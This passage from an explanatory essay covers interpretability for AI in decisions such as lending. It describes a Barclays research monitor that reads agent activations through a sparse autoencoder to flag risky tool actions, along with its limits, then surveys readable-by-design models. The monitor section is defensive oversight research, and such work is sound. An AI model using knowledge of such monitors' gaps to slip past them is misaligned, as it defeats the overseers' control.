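2. A sparse autoencoder, a separate network, rewrites that activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once.
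3. A logistic regression on selected features estimates whether the task needs a tool. A second classifier rates the next tool action as low, medium or high risk.
4. The bank can allow the action, block it or send it to a person for review.

The reviewer can see which features triggered the alert, along with short descriptions that another language model wrote for some of them. A simpler monitor that used the raw activity predicted better but gave the reviewer nothing comparable to inspect. Tatsat and Shater gave up a little accuracy to make the monitor more interpretable.

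Tatsat and Shater base their risk ratings on groups of keywords, so a high rating means that an action resembles sending a message or logging in, not that it would cost the bank money. They also removed the most important features to see whether the monitor's prediction changed. They did not test whether removing the features changed what the agent did, and they say their results do not establish what causes its actions.

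The Barclays monitor needs access to a model's internal activity, which the two open models used, GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 3 27B, allow. A bank that rents a closed model would depend on the provider for this access. In October 2026, Mannix (2026), in *Barclays built a system to spot AI agents that might go rogue*, still described the monitor as a research setup, so it is evidence of a bank's interest but not of routine use. In an earlier paper, Tatsat and Shater (2025) called mechanistic interpretability "not yet widely adopted".

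### Language models built to be readable

Some researchers apply Rudin's advice to the language model itself and constrain its form before training. The simplest version is a concept bottleneck. In 2024 Sun and colleagues built one to classify texts, using concepts such as whether a review complains about the service. Its accuracy was close to that of an ordinary language model trained on the same task.

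Writing text is harder, because choosing the next word requires more information than a short list of concepts can hold. Sun and colleagues therefore added unnamed units alongside the concepts and trained those units not to duplicate the concepts' information. A person can see that the concept "negative review" is active and turn it down to get a more positive text, but she can't tell from the concepts why the model chose a particular word, since the unnamed units also contribute to that choice.

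OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers (2025) constrain the connections instead. Gao and colleagues trained small language models while forcing nearly all the weights to be zero, so that each unit connects to only a few others. They then removed every part the model didn't need for a given task. One remaining circuit chooses the right mark to close quoted text in Python code. One unit detects that a quotation mark has occurred, a second records whether it was single or double, and a later step finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end. People can follow the whole circuit and check that the model depends on it.

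On simple tasks, the circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with similar performance. However, a sparse model needs roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as an ordinary model of equal capability, and Gao and colleagues had not managed to keep larger models equally readable. Nobody could build a frontier model this way with such computing requirements, and we can learn little about how a model would judge a loan from a circuit for closing quotation marks.

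Guide Labs, an American start-up, released a larger model, Steerling, with 8 billion weights in February 2026. Before choosing a word, Steerling splits its internal state into about 33,000 concepts that its developers specified, about 100,000 that it found during training, and a remainder. Each part adds directly to the score of every possible next word. Suppose "refuse" scores 2.0, with 1.1 from a concept for credit risk, 0.6 from one for formal letters and 0.3 from the remainder. A reader can see how much each part contributed, and can remove the credit-risk concept and calculate the new score of 0.9.

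She still can't follow how the earlier layers decided that credit risk was relevant. As with concept bottlenecks for images, only the last step is readable, and a concept may not mean exactly what its name suggests. According to Guide Labs, the concepts supply more than 84% of the contribution to each word, and the model performs similarly to models trained on two to seven times as much text. This suggests that a readable last step can require far fewer resources than sparse weights. But Steerling is far less capable than a frontier model, and its results do not show whether the design would work at that scale.

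### Redesign, study or keep out

A redesigned model can guarantee that its readable part is used to produce the answer, which neither written reasoning nor a trace guarantees. So far, that part is either a small circuit or the last step of a much larger calculation. Studying models after training works on the systems people already use, without reducing their capability, but the resulting explanations are approximations. An approximation is acceptable for a developer who can test a suspicion or a bank that can measure a monitor's errors, but not for someone who must accept a refusal based on it.

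The remaining option is to keep frontier models out of decisions that a readable model can make. This is possible now, and the comparisons above suggest that for loans, bail and many hospital risks it would usually lose little or no accuracy. A bank could still use a frontier model to write its software, with a monitor checking the agent, while scoring loans with an EBM. A language model could also help build the scoring model.

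The choice is hardest when decisions depend on long documents or on data like Visa's, because a readable model may be much less accurate there. Banning frontier models in these cases could lead to more wrong decisions, but allowing them would give the people affected reasons that nobody can verify. An organisation can reduce this conflict by having a language model extract facts that people can check, then having a readable model make the decision from those facts. For each task, it has to measure whether the extracted facts retain enough of the information.
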